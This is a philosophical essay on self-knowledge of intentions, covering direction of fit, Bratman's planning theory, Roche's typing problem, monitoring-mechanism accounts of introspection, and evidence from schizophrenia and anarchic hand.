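# How a Mind Could Know Its Own Intentions

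## What makes a mental state an intention

An intention is a mental state that settles an agent on doing something and tends to make the agent do it. Minds also represent actions in memories, predictions, fantasies and wishes, but most of these don't lead to action. People usually think they can tell these states apart. When asked what she is about to do, a person answers at once, without looking for evidence. Philosophers of mind and action ask how a mind could have this knowledge, and whether it could have it before the action begins. Psychologists and neuroscientists have run experiments that bear on the question, and researchers have recently put versions of it to language models, the AI systems that produce text.

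Several kinds of mental state can share the thought *I go to the door*. A woman sitting in a chair might remember going to the door an hour ago. She might predict that she will go, because the bell rings most evenings at six and she always answers it. She might daydream about going and finding an old friend on the step, or wish she could go while her leg is in plaster. Or she might intend to go. Apart from tense, each state represents the same act by the same person, but only the intention settles that she will get up.

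Philosophers distinguish a mental state's content from its attitude type. The content is what the state represents, here her going to the door. The attitude type is the stance she takes toward that content, such as remembering it, wishing for it or intending it. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, draws a parallel with speech. "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" both concern the door's being shut, but the first asserts it and the second commands it. Someone who accepts the assertion, and also accepts that Professor Smith is away if the door is shut, can conclude that Smith is away. The command does not support that conclusion. Similarly, a belief that the door is shut and a desire that it be shut play different roles in a person's reasoning, even if they have the same content.

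### Direction of fit

Beliefs and intentions have what philosophers call opposite directions of fit. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, gives the usual rough definition. When a belief does not match the world, there is pressure to revise the belief, but when an intention or a desire does not match, the pressure is on the person to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose he puts margarine in his basket, but "butter" is written on the paper. The shopper has made a mistake in his shopping if the paper is his list, but if it is the detective's record, the detective has made a mistake in writing and can fix it by correcting the record.

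The woman's memory and her prediction are like the detective's record, since each is wrong if the facts are otherwise. Her wish and her intention are like the shopping list. The fantasy is harder to place. If she daydreams of a friend on the step and nobody is there, she has made no error and has nothing to revise, so the fantasy seems to lack the direction of fit of a belief. Nor does having the fantasy require her to fetch a friend. Archer still groups fantasy with belief, because a person can reason validly inside a fantasy, as someone playing Harry Potter at a convention can. On this account, a false belief calls for revision because belief aims at truth, which fantasy does not. Grano has similar trouble with the verbs "pretend" and "dream", and Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, oppose using the notion to distinguish belief from desire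 at all.

Even if philosophers could repair the notion, it would not be enough to distinguish an intention to go to the door from a wish to go, because both are fulfilled by a change in the world. Some other feature must separate the two.

### What an intention does

On the most influential proposal, a state is an intention because of its causal role, meaning what typically produces it and what it produces in turn. Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts from intentions about the future and asks why people have them when they could decide everything on the spot. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at later times, and they can do so only if some matters stay decided.

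His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will fly on Sunday and prompts him to reason about means, in this case how to get from the hotel to the airport. His other plans limit the options. He is planning to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not treat an afternoon limousine as an option, though it would otherwise suit him. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit his plans, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

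An intention also resists reconsideration. Bratman imagines arriving at a theatre to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or learning on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. Either discovery might have changed his choice if he were deciding afresh. But reopening the question takes time and can disrupt other arrangements that depend on the plan. He concludes that it can be reasonable to keep an intention that one would reasonably have dropped on reflection. He adds that whether people reconsider is mostly a matter of habit rather than deliberation.

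Ordinary desires are not like this. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of a man who would like to play basketball today and would also like to finish a paper today, but knows that he cannot do both. He can have both desires without being irrational, but he would be open to criticism if he *intended* to do both. An intention is also not simply the strongest desire, because people sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally. The intention then contains a commitment that cannot come from a difference in strength.

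An intention is harder to distinguish from a belief about one's own future, because the same words can express either. "I am going to fail this exam" may be a gloomy forecast or the announcement of a plan. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the remark, as Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. The forecaster might reply "I've failed every other one in this class", which is evidence. The planner might reply that he wants to annoy his parents, which is a reason for failing. An intention also leads to planning how to carry it out, whereas someone who merely predicts that he will lie awake tonight does not plan how to do so.

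Some philosophers deny that intention is a distinct state. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that intending to do something is simply believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. As evidence for some link between intention and belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) cites Paul Grice's observation that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. Bratman, however, sees no inconsistency in supposing that a video-game player intends to hit a difficult target he thinks he will probably miss. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older reduction of intentions to pairs of desires and beliefs. Some followers of Anscombe deny that intending is a mental state at all and say it is a way of being already under way towards the action, however little one has done. A plan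 to blink at three o'clock tomorrow is a difficult case for this view, because it seems to need no steps beforehand.

These disputes are mostly about what plays the role, and they leave the role itself largely intact. Sinhababu, for example, treats it as a fact that intentions control conduct, have inertia and contribute to further reasoning, and holds that a desire-belief theory has to explain this. So the functional description is a reasonable place to begin, whatever one thinks an intention ultimately is. But it raises a problem for self-knowledge, because the role consists of causes and effects, and it is not obvious that a person can identify these from her current state.

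### Intentions for later, intentions for now, and motor representations

The examples so far have been intentions about what to do later. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three levels at which a mind specifies and controls an action. A distal intention concerns an action that may be an hour or several years away. Its content is largely conceptual and leaves many details undecided. A proximal intention is an intention to start now, and it fits the plan to the situation the agent can see. The motor level, below both, sets the details of movement. At lunch the woman decides to answer the door at six. At six she gets up to answer it, and as she reaches out, her motor system shapes her hand to the handle. On this model, her mind keeps using the distal intention after the proximal one takes over, to check that the action still serves her reasons for it.

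Not every action involves all three. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) borrows John Searle's example of a man who is thinking about a philosophical problem and suddenly gets up and paces the room. He paces intentionally, but he formed no intention to do so beforehand, so a search for an earlier plan would find nothing.

The motor level can also respond before the others do. In an experiment that Pacherie describes, people pointing at a green target were told to follow it if it jumped but to stop if it changed colour. When it did both, they often failed to stop. In a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds, they made fast corrections in mid-movement and pointed at the new position. She takes this to show that the motor level has dynamics of its own, which the proximal intention does not entirely control.

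It is disputed whether anything at this level should be called an "intention". Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, point out that the brain also forms motor representations when a person merely imagines an action or watches someone else perform it. They therefore call a motor representation a motor intention only if its function is to bring about the action it represents. Motor intentions thus differ from other motor representations in their role, just as intentions differ from fantasies.

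Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, go further and deny that motor representations are intentions of any kind. They grant that some motor representations represent outcomes, such as grasping a cup, and guide action towards them, but argue that they differ from intentions in format. A line on a map and written directions can give the same route, but their formats affect what one can do with them. Intentions, they argue, have a propositional format, like sentences, and so can serve as premises and conclusions in practical reasoning, which motor representations cannot. They then face what they call the interface problem, which is to explain how intentions and motor representations come to agree. For example, a person who intends to drink from a cup needs a grip suited to drinking rather than to turning the cup upside down. They propose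 that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it, much as one might point to a thing instead of describing it.

In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo objects that some of Pacherie's motor intentions violate the constraints on intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say these constraints include conscious accessibility and consistency with the agent's other plans. They reply that motor intentions meet the consistency requirement indirectly, because higher-level intentions constrain which ones arise, but they concede that people have only partial access to their motor intentions. For the question of self-knowledge, it seems best to keep "intention" for the two levels above motor intentions. Otherwise almost everyone would count as ignorant of their own intentions because they cannot say how their fingers will close on a door handle.

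### Goals, motives and the reasons behind an intention

A long-term goal is an outcome that a person pursues over time, often through many separate intentions. The woman may have the goal of staying on good terms with her neighbours. She can have that goal for years without it settling what she will do this evening, and going to the door may be one of many things she does to achieve it. There is no sharp line between long-term goals and distal intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe a person who settles on attending a conference and then forms narrower intentions to arrange travel and book a room. They also cite the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's distinction between intentions that specify only what one will do and those that add when, where and how, such as "if the bell rings, I will go to the door". The more specific kind makes people more likely to follow through. If a goal has led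 to no intention of either kind, it may be of very little use in predicting what the person is about to do.

A motive is the reason behind an intention. Anscombe treats motive as the wider notion, because some motives don't concern a future result. A man who kills out of revenge acts because of something that has already happened. Saying that a man acted out of friendship puts his action in a certain light but doesn't identify any further result he wanted. So two people can share an intention and differ in motive, as when both go to the door intending the same thing, one out of gratitude to the visitor, who nursed her through an illness, and the other out of politeness.

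Knowing what one intends is separate from knowing why one intends it. A woman might know that she is going to let her brother in but be wrong that she is doing it from affection. Anscombe ties the two more closely. She defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, though she allows the answer "For no particular reason". Speaks thinks self-deception refutes any version of this account that requires agents to know the true explanation of what they do, and this seems right. Evidence that people are mistaken about their motives therefore does not by itself show that they are mistaken about their intentions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments exposed people's ignorance of what influenced their choices, still allowed that people can know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's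 *Introspection* (2010) notes.

### Knowing an intention as one's own

A self-ascription is a judgement or report that one is in a certain mental state, such as "I intend to go to the door". A sincere self-ascription can be false, and a person can reach a true one in several ways. For example, she might notice that she has put down her book and picked up her keys, and conclude that she must be going out. A friend watching her could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

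People commonly suppose that they have privileged access to their own minds, a way of knowing them that is more secure than any way others have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two common ideas about introspection, that it gives especially secure knowledge and that no one else can use it to learn about one's mind. The second could be true without the first. A faculty for inspecting one's own intentions could be full of errors even if no one else could use it, just as a diary that only its owner can read may be. Privileged access to an intention also wouldn't tell a person whether she will carry it out. The woman may trip on the rug before she reaches the door, even if she knew perfectly well that she intended to go there.

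There are four competing views of how people know what they intend. On the detection view, a mechanism in the mind registers intentions and reports them. On the interpretive view, people lack this direct access and infer their intentions from evidence about themselves, much as they infer other people's. On the transparency view, the woman answers the question "Do I intend to go?" by considering whether to go, and she comes to know her intention in deciding. The fourth view descends from Anscombe, who held that agents have practical knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, which does not rest on observation. On this view, to intend something is already to know it in a certain way, so the woman has no further state to look for.

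## Why an intention is hard to recognise from within

All four views respond to the problem that an intention's causal role poses for self-knowledge. Some of the effects in that role, including the action itself, have not happened yet when a person says what she intends.

### Content and type

Roche (2013), in *Self-Knowledge*, divides the recognition of a mental state into two tasks. The content task is to work out what the state represents, and the typing task is to work out what type of attitude it is. When the woman in the chair judges that she intends to go to the door, she gets the content wrong if she actually intends to go to the window, and the type wrong if she only wishes she could go to the door.

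A mind could do the content task by copying. Suppose the woman has a state that represents her going to the door. A mechanism could take that representation and put it inside a longer one, *I intend to go to the door*. Nichols and Stich propose a monitoring mechanism that would do this in *Reading One's Own Mind*. The self-ascription would then have the right content automatically.

Copying does not work for the attitude type. The judgement "I intend to go to the door" is a belief about an intention. If the mechanism copied the type along with the content, the result would be another intention to go to the door, and the person would have learned nothing about her mind. The same is true of hopes, fears and wishes, because a self-ascription is always a belief, whatever state it is about. So something other than the content has to select "I intend" rather than "I wish" or "I expect", since all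 three states can share the same content. Alvin Goldman, in a chapter of Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000), asks how a person decides that he desires a cookie rather than that he believes he will get one.

A mind may not be able to tell its intentions from its wishes by where they are stored, because states of the same type need not be near each other in the brain. Cognitive scientists draw diagrams with one box for beliefs and another for desires, but each box stands for a set of states with similar causes and effects rather than a place in the brain.

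### The argument from causal role

Roche argues that the typing task is a serious problem for any theory in which the mind inspects its own states. Here is an outline of the argument, applied to intention.

1. A state is an intention because of its causal role.
2. A causal role is relational, since it consists of the state's connections with its causes, its effects and other states. It is also partly dispositional, since it includes what the state would do in circumstances that may never arise.
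3. Inspecting an item on its own does not reveal its relational or dispositional properties.
4. So inspecting a state on its own does not reveal that it is an intention.
5. A mechanism that recognises intentions by inspecting them must therefore detect some other property, which the state has in itself and which reliably goes with the role.

Goldman made much of this case in 1993, and he restates it in the *Metarepresentations* chapter using his own intention to cook shrimp for dinner. He can tell that he has this intention without knowing what caused it, and before he has bought any shrimp. Calling the intention a disposition to buy and cook shrimp when the time comes does not help, because it is unclear how anyone could detect what a state *would* do. He was arguing against a theory about ordinary concepts, which holds that people understand words like "intend" purely through laws about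 causes and effects. Roche needs only the weaker premise that causal role in fact determines attitude type, however people understand the words. He takes this to be fairly uncontroversial among philosophers of psychology.

Goldman also objected that the theory would require too much computation, because each state's role involves many other states and the number of connections to check could become unmanageable. Pust (1995) replied that this objection defeats only an implausible version of the theory, which concerns how people ascribe contents to themselves. If he is right, the objection does not apply to how people identify a state's type, and the argument has to rest on the five steps.

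*Content and Self-Knowledge* (Boghossian 1989) gives a parallel argument about content. Many philosophers hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and that this makes it hard to see how she could know the content by looking inward. Boghossian argues that the difficulty would remain even if only internal facts mattered. On the leading account of those facts, a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role in reasoning and deliberation. To know that she has just had a thought about water, the thinker would apparently have to know that role. But as Hume observed, nobody can discover what a thing causes merely by inspecting it, without seeing how it behaves over time.

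This problem appears to affect the content task too, though copying partly answers it there. A self-ascription that reuses a thought about water will itself be about water, whether or not anything has checked the thought's role. Philosophers can dispute whether that is enough for knowledge, but copying doesn't provide even this partial answer for attitude type.

Boghossian grants that people often recognise things without knowing what makes them what they are. For example, one can see that a coin is round while knowing nothing about the arrangement of molecules at its edge that makes it round. The third step relies on a narrower principle, that nobody can tell *by mere inspection* that an object has a relational property. People can recognise a dime's value at a glance, even though that value depends on economic and social arrangements, but they rely on the words "ten cents" and the coin's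 distinctive size and design. If all coins looked exactly alike and a coin's value depended on which mint had produced it, looking at the coin would not reveal its value.

Knowledge does not require ruling out every possible mistake. A person can know that she is holding a dime without having checked for perfect counterfeits. But this does little to help with intentions. The possibility that she only wishes or expects to go is less far-fetched than a perfect counterfeit, because people often have wishes and expectations about their own actions.

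Roche uses a wedding ring to explain what an inspecting mechanism would need. An observer meets John, who is married and wears a ring on his ring finger. The observer detects the ring directly, meaning that he would not have registered it if John had not been wearing it. He also concludes that John is married, but he detects this only indirectly, because he would have concluded the same if John had been single and worn the same ring. The reliability of his method therefore depends on how closely wearing such a ring correlates with being married.

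### Is there a marker?

An inner mechanism would need a detectable sign of intention, as a wedding ring is a sign of marriage. Roche first requires that, for each causal role that defines an attitude type, there be a detectable property that all and only the mental states with that role have. He then relaxes this in two ways. Intentions need not all share one property, because a mechanism could respond to either of two properties if every intention had one or the other and nothing else had either. The match can also be imperfect, because the mechanism has to be highly reliable but not infallible. His final condition is that, for each role, there is a directly detectable property, or set of properties, that "mostly all and mostly only" the states with that role have.

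In 2000 Goldman proposed that desires, beliefs and other attitudes have features in conscious experience that a person can introspect. He held that these features are not dispositions, so a person would not have to detect what a state would do. Roche doubts that there are enough of these features to distinguish hopes, fears and imaginings as well as beliefs, desires and intentions. He suspects that people who attend to their own experience will not find a distinctive feel for each. He considers whether there might be just two feels, one for states with the direction of fit of belief and one for states with that of desire, but these would not distinguish intentions from wishes, which have the same direction of fit. States that are not conscious presumably have no feel, so a mechanism that detected them would have to use something else. By 2006 Goldman had abandoned this answer in favour of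 neural properties.

Perhaps the mind instead tags its representations, so that the same content has one label when a person intends it and another when she wishes for it. A state that never had any tendency to produce planning or action would still not be an intention, whatever its label. Roche allows that a tag could help give a state its role, but he sees little reason to believe in such tags when neural properties could do the same. He regards neural properties as the best candidates because a state's physical make-up plainly affects what it can cause.

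The main worry about neural properties is that very different physical states might play the same role. Roche compares them to corkscrews, which can have one lever or two arms but still remove corks. If intentions vary in this way, his condition could still hold, because it permits a set of properties. It would fail if the variety were too great for any mechanism to track. In 2013 Roche knew of no data on how the brain realises these attitudes, and he left the matter open.

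A mind with a separate detector for each type of attitude might seem to need no marker, because whatever reached the intention detector would count as an intention. Goldman suggested in 2006 that this would solve the problem, but rejected it as wasteful. Roche replies that it only moves the problem, since something must ensure that intentions, and not wishes, reach that detector. Either the brain keeps all its intentions close to the detector, which is implausible, or the detector responds to a property that intentions have and wishes lack, which would be a marker.

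The five-step argument applies only to a mechanism that examines a state and classifies it. Roche notes that some remarks by the philosopher David Armstrong suggest a simpler picture, on which a mental state just causes the belief that one is in it. Intentions would then tend to cause beliefs such as "I intend to go" without anything having to examine and classify them. Roche sets this picture aside because it is too unlike perception to be the kind of theory he is examining, but that doesn't show it is false. Its defenders would still have to explain why intentions cause this belief and wishes do not. The explanation might lie in how intentions connect with other states rather than in anything found by examining an intention alone.

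Even a reliable marker might not provide the sort of knowledge people think they have of their intentions. Boghossian says that a person does not strictly see that a coin is worth ten cents, but infers it from the coin's appearance and what she knows about coins. Nobody seems to infer her own intentions this way. One reply is that the mechanism exploits the correlation between marker and intention, so the person need not know about it. But Boghossian is sympathetic to the view that reliability is not enough for justification. He describes Sam, who has a genuine power of clairvoyance and one day comes to believe, for no apparent reason, that the President is in New York. The belief is true and the power is reliable, but Sam seems unjustified. This seems to be largely because he has also seen many news reports placing the President in Washington. A woman who believes that she is about to answer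 the door usually has no such evidence against her belief.

### Can people know their intentions only in retrospect?

If there is no marker, it may seem that people can know their intentions only in retrospect, by seeing what their states lead them to do. This claim can mean several things, which an example will help to separate. Suppose Daniel decides at eleven at night to run at dawn. Within fifteen minutes he has set an alarm, left his running shoes by the door and told his sister he can't have breakfast with her. When the alarm rings, he turns it off and sleeps until eight.

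On the most radical interpretation, a state becomes an intention only when it produces an action. Daniel's state never produced a run, so he never intended to run, and at eleven there was nothing for him to know. The argument from causal role does not support this conclusion, because a causal role includes tendencies, and a thing can have a tendency that it never displays, as a glass can be fragile and never break. The claim also has strange consequences. If Daniel would have run but a power cut at three stopped his alarm, the power cut would mean that he had no intention four hours earlier, at eleven. It would also be wrong to say that he changed his mind at dawn, because there would have been no intention for him to abandon. Experiments on the timing of intention raise a separate question, whether a suitable state exists in the brain before people act.

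A defender could say, more plausibly, that "acting" includes planning, so the state becomes an intention as soon as it starts to affect what the person plans or does. But then Daniel had an intention by the time he set his alarm, so there was already something for him to know before dawn.

A more moderate claim, about evidence only, is that at eleven Daniel either intended to run or did not, but nobody, including Daniel, could tell which until the morning. This fits the common thought that what people do reveals what they meant to do. But his staying in bed is poor evidence of what he intended the night before. He may only have wished to be the sort of person who runs. He may have had a real intention and dropped it when he felt how cold the room was, or kept it and been too weak-willed to act on it. A run would not have settled the question either, since he might have resolved nothing the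 night before and decided when he woke. To choose among these explanations, we would want to know how he behaved the previous evening, and if that behaviour is evidence in the morning, it was already evidence at a quarter past eleven.

This leaves the weakest claim, that people learn of an intention from its effects, some of which come before the action. Bratman's account of planning shows what these early effects might be. Daniel has taken steps towards running and no longer treats an early breakfast as an option, and he can notice this before he goes to bed. He would then know of his intention hours before the run, and his knowledge would be retrospective only in that it came after he had formed the intention.

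The evidence is fallible, and some is stronger than the rest. A man who merely hopes he will feel like running might also set an alarm and put out his shoes, just in case. Turning down breakfast is stronger evidence if Daniel would have enjoyed it, because he has given something up for the run.

The reply from early effects still has trouble explaining how quickly people know their intentions. At eleven, before he has touched the alarm, Daniel can already say that he is going running, just as Goldman could report his plan for the shrimp before he went shopping. Boghossian makes a similar point about passing thoughts. Someone thinks that even bad composers sometimes write great arias, and she knows at once that she thought it, before the thought could have affected her behaviour. The causes of an intention may help, since they are part of its role and come before it. If Daniel has just weighed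 a run against an extra hour of sleep and favoured the run, he has evidence of his intention before it has had any effects. Goldman would object that he can tell what he intends without knowing what caused the intention.

Daniel's evidence from within raises another problem. As he brushes his teeth, he finds himself thinking about the path by the river. If he is planning his route, this is a sign that he intends to run, but he may be daydreaming, and the path could look the same in his mind either way. To use the thought as evidence, he has to work out what type of thought it is, so he faces the typing task again. Boghossian raises a general version of this problem. If people knew all their beliefs by inference, they would have to know one belief before they could infer another, and the regress would never end. His argument depends on the requirement that a person must know her evidence and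 grasp how it supports her conclusion. Someone who rejects this requirement can say that the planning influences Daniel's judgement without his first having to identify it as planning. The shoes by the door do not raise this problem, because they are not a mental state, but his sister could see them too, so they give him no privileged access to his intention.

### Does the self-ascription make the intention?

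Perhaps Daniel does not need to discover an intention, because saying "I'm going to run tomorrow" helps to give him one. Boghossian reports a similar view about jealousy, on which there may be no fact about whether a person is jealous until she judges that she is. Her judgement then makes itself true, and she needs no evidence for it.

This treatment looks promising for intention. Once Daniel has told himself that he is going for a run, he may treat the question as settled and start planning around it, which is part of what an intention does. A vague wish could become an intention in this way. Identifying the type of state would then partly involve making the state fit the description.

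But helping to produce an intention does not guarantee it. The philosopher Tyler Burge drew attention to judgements such as "I am thinking that writing requires concentration", which cannot be false, because making the judgement involves thinking the thought. Boghossian points out that judgements about beliefs, desires or fears can be false, since one can judge that one fears something without fearing it. The same seems true of intentions, since Daniel could sincerely tell himself that he intends to run while having no tendency to plan for it or to get up. Even for thoughts, the guarantee fails after the slightest delay. The judgement "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can be false, because making it does not require that the earlier thought occurred. Many reports of intention are also about states that began earlier. If Daniel's sister asks him at midnight what he is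 doing in the morning, his answer may strengthen his resolve, but it cannot create an intention that he has already had for an hour.

Boghossian also argues more generally against the idea that self-knowledge needs no evidence. People learn more about their thoughts by paying attention to them, adults are mostly better than children at reporting their inner states, and people make mistakes about themselves. These facts are easier to explain if self-knowledge depends on picking up information, which a person can do well or badly. The objection works against the claim that a self-ascription is *always* enough to make itself true, but it has less force against the modest claim that self-ascriptions sometimes strengthen the states they describe, because that claim allows for mistakes. On the modest claim, though, Daniel's remark at eleven is partly a prediction about its own effects on him. To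 know whether it is true, he would need some idea of how much difference such remarks usually make, and his record on previous mornings would be good evidence of that.

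## The view that the mind detects its intentions

On the detection view, people know their intentions much as they know what is in front of them. The philosopher David Armstrong, who defended the view from the 1960s, described introspection as "a perception-like awareness of current states and activities in our own mind". The comparison with perception has two conditions, which Roche takes from Sydney Shoemaker, a critic of the view. The first is that the thing perceived causes the belief about it, through a mechanism that normally produces true beliefs, as a tree causes the belief that there is a tree. The second is that the thing could exist without being perceived, as the tree would exist even if nobody looked at it. On this view, the woman's intention to go to the door causes her belief that she has it in the same way, and she could have had the intention without the belief.

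Introspection can lack other features of perception. It has no organ, but Armstrong pointed out that people also sense the position of their limbs without a single organ for doing so. Introspection also does not seem to involve an extra layer of sensation. Someone with a sore knee feels the pain but does not seem to have a further sensation of it.

The view gives a simple explanation of privileged access. The woman's brain contains a mechanism connected to her intentions, and her friends' brains do not. Armstrong thought this was merely a fact about how people are built. He could conceive of someone detecting another person's states directly, which is what he took believers in telepathy to be claiming. The view also allows for mistakes, since perception is fallible. Most importantly, a detector would not need evidence from behaviour, so Daniel could know at eleven o'clock that he intends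 to run at dawn, before he has touched his alarm.

### The monitoring mechanism

Nichols and Stich developed the view in most detail, and they start from how much people can report about their thinking while sitting still. In experiments they cite, people talked aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and researchers compared what they said with the steps the calculation requires. In another study, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, and then said how they had done it. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, which an observer could hardly have worked out by watching them, and the more letters they recalled, the longer they had taken to answer.

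The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in a review of Nichols and Stich's 2003 book *Mindreading*, objects that thinking aloud does not require self-knowledge. To say that today is Monday, a person needs a belief about Monday, which her language system can put into words, but she doesn't need a belief about that belief. Some remarks about the future may work the same way. When the woman says "I'm going to the door", she may be voicing her intention rather than reporting that she has one. But this would not explain how she can answer when someone asks whether she intends to go or only wishes she could.

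For that she needs a belief about her own state, and Nichols and Stich's mechanism would produce it as follows.

1. Something activates the mechanism, such as a question about her plans.
2. It copies the representation *I go to the door* from her intention. The intention itself stays in place and continues to guide her planning.
3. It embeds the copy in a ready-made form, "I intend that ...", which gives *I intend that I go to the door*.
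4. It stores the result among her beliefs, where she can use it in reasoning and speech.

Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, compares this mechanism to the specialised systems behind perception. These work fast and use little information from the rest of the mind, so two lines can still look unequal to a person who knows they are the same length. The monitoring mechanism does no general reasoning either. If Nichols is right, its output should be fairly safe from wishful thinking. Daniel may like to think of himself as a runner, but the mechanism would not use that opinion to detect his intentions.

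Nichols and Stich limit the mechanism to detecting states. They hold that people explain their own behaviour with a "theory of mind", the same information about how minds work that they use to understand others. They can therefore accept that people are often wrong about why they act. In one study, people who had taken a placebo and been warned that it would cause palpitations tolerated stronger electric shocks, yet most denied that the warning had affected them. On Nichols and Stich's account, these people reasoned wrongly about causes, so their mistake doesn't show that they failed to detect their current states.

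Nichols also appeals to evidence from infants. An experimenter tasted crackers and broccoli and showed by her expression which she liked. Fourteen-month-olds shared the crackers, which they preferred, regardless of her expression. Eighteen-month-olds took her expression into account. Nichols infers that the younger children could detect their own desires before they could detect hers. But a child who likes crackers might hand them over because she likes them, without believing anything about her own desires. The study therefore seems to be weak evidence for a monitoring mechanism.

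Nichols and Stich say the mechanism would be "trivial to implement", and this simplicity is one of its main attractions. Carruthers calls it largely illusory. A person has millions of stored beliefs, so a mechanism that monitored them all would need a sophisticated way of searching them. If it monitored only the beliefs that were active at the time, it would need connections to the many separate systems in which a belief can be active. He thinks the same is true of desires and intentions. The objection may be less serious for intentions about the future, since people have far fewer of these than beliefs, and planning must already have access to them. A monitor might be able to use the connections that planning uses.

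### What the mechanism would have to respond to

The third step of the procedure tacitly requires the mechanism to identify the state's type, and Nichols and Stich do not explain how it does this. In their diagrams, the mechanism takes the representation from an intention box, but the box only stands for a causal role, so the mechanism still needs a way to find a state with that role.

Goldman proposed early on that the mechanism responds to how a state feels. Nichols and Stich distinguish two versions. In the weaker version, the feeling shows only the type of state. They reply that this cannot be a full account of self-awareness because it leaves the state's content unexplained. In the stronger version, the feeling shows the content too. Goldman supported this by noting that someone who says "I'm off to the bank" already knows whether she means a riverbank or a place to deposit money. Nichols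 and Stich answer that she must have some way of knowing, but it need not be a feeling. As far as they can tell, believing that 17 is prime feels no different from believing that 19 is prime.

Nichols and Stich's objection to the stronger version is convincing, but the weaker version would supply what their own theory lacks. A mind could copy the content of a state and use a feeling to identify its type. They also complain that nobody knows how to build a mechanism that responds to feelings, whereas theirs would be easy to build. This comparison unfairly leaves out the part of their mechanism that chooses between "intend" and "wish". Roche's suspicion that intentions have no distinctive feeling is a better reason to doubt the combined proposal.

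Goldman's later proposal replaces feelings with neural properties. A process in the brain responds to some physical feature of a mental state and classifies the state as, for example, a pain or an intention. He could cite the neuroscientist A. D. Craig, whose work suggests that different bodily sensations have dedicated neural circuits. Goldman admits that beliefs and intentions probably have no such circuits, but says this does not matter because the circuits belong to the "front end" of a mental event, which introspection is not concerned with. Roche finds this reply hard to understand. Goldman does at least concede that the evidence about sensations does not carry over to intentions. His proposal could still be true, but it would need separate evidence.

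Nichols and Stich leave open a third possibility, that each type of state has a separate monitor. As Roche argued, this only moves the problem, but it can be tested. Mark Engelbert and Peter Carruthers argued in 2010 that if there were separate monitors, or one monitor with separate channels, damage should sometimes affect one monitor or channel and spare the others. Some people would then be able to report their beliefs but not their desires, or what they see but not what they hear. Engelbert and Carruthers took the apparent absence of such people as evidence against the view.

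### Delusions of control, thought insertion and anarchic hand

Nichols and Stich thought that some people do have a broken monitor. Their main examples are people with schizophrenia who have passivity experiences. In delusions of control, people believe that something else is controlling their movements. One patient described reaching for a comb and watching his fingers pick up a pen, and said he was a puppet moved by "cosmic strings". In thought insertion, people believe that some thoughts in their minds are not their own. In thought withdrawal, they believe that something is removing their thoughts.

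The psychologist Christopher Frith proposed in the 1980s and early 1990s that these patients have a defect in "central monitoring". He suggested that people are normally aware of an intention to make a particular response before they make it. Someone who lost this awareness would not know what she was going to say until she had said it. Her own actions would surprise her, and she might conclude that they were not hers.

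Frith and his colleagues tested the idea with video games in which people used a joystick to follow a target, designed so that players would make mistakes. Healthy players quickly corrected their mistakes even when they could not see the results on the screen, which Frith took to show that they were monitoring the response they had intended. Acutely ill patients with schizophrenia corrected their mistakes normally when they could see the results. Without that feedback, they often failed to correct them, but only if they had passivity experiences. A later study by Mlakar and colleagues had similar results.

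These results suggest that the patients lacked some information about their own movements, but they do not show that the patients lacked knowledge of their intentions. Correcting a joystick requires a signal about the current movement, and the motor system might use that signal without the player forming any belief about what she intends, as happened with the fast corrections in Pacherie's pointing example. The patient with the comb also seems to have known what he was reaching for, although he denied controlling his hand.

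Anarchic hand is a neurological condition in which one hand makes skilled, purposeful movements that the person does not intend and cannot stop. At dinner, one woman's left hand picked fish bones out of the leftovers and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. Another patient had begun to take off her glasses with one hand when the other came up to keep them on. These patients know that the hand is part of their body. Nichols and Stich suggest that the movements come from desires the patients have but cannot detect, perhaps because their monitors are damaged.

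It seems at least as likely that the women's reports are accurate. As Bratman argued, an intention fits with a person's other plans, but these movements disrupt what the patient is trying to do. If the movement comes from a process that her planning does not control, she is right that she did not intend it, and her monitor has not failed to detect an intention. The condition would then be a failure of control rather than of self-knowledge.

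### The comparator model

Frith later changed his explanation of delusions of control. In work from 2000 onwards, which Roche summarises, he and his colleagues attributed the delusions to a fault in the system that controls movement, particularly in its predictions, and no longer to a failure to monitor intentions.

Suppose the woman has reached the door and her hand is by her side. Her motor system represents a goal (her hand on the handle) and estimates where her hand is now. It uses the difference between the two to work out a sequence of commands to her muscles. It then uses a copy of those commands to predict how her arm will move and what she will feel. If the prediction falls short of the goal, the system can revise the commands before she moves. Once she moves, the prediction prepares her for what she feels. Researchers call this a comparator model because the system compares predictions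 with goals and with actual feedback.

Suppose the system fails to make the prediction, or makes it but the woman is not aware of it. Roche finds both suggestions in Frith's work. Her hand still goes to the handle, because the commands are sound, but the movement is unexpected and does not feel intentional. Since the movement achieves a purpose, she may think somebody else's intention produced it. This would explain how patients can act effectively and still deny that they are in control.

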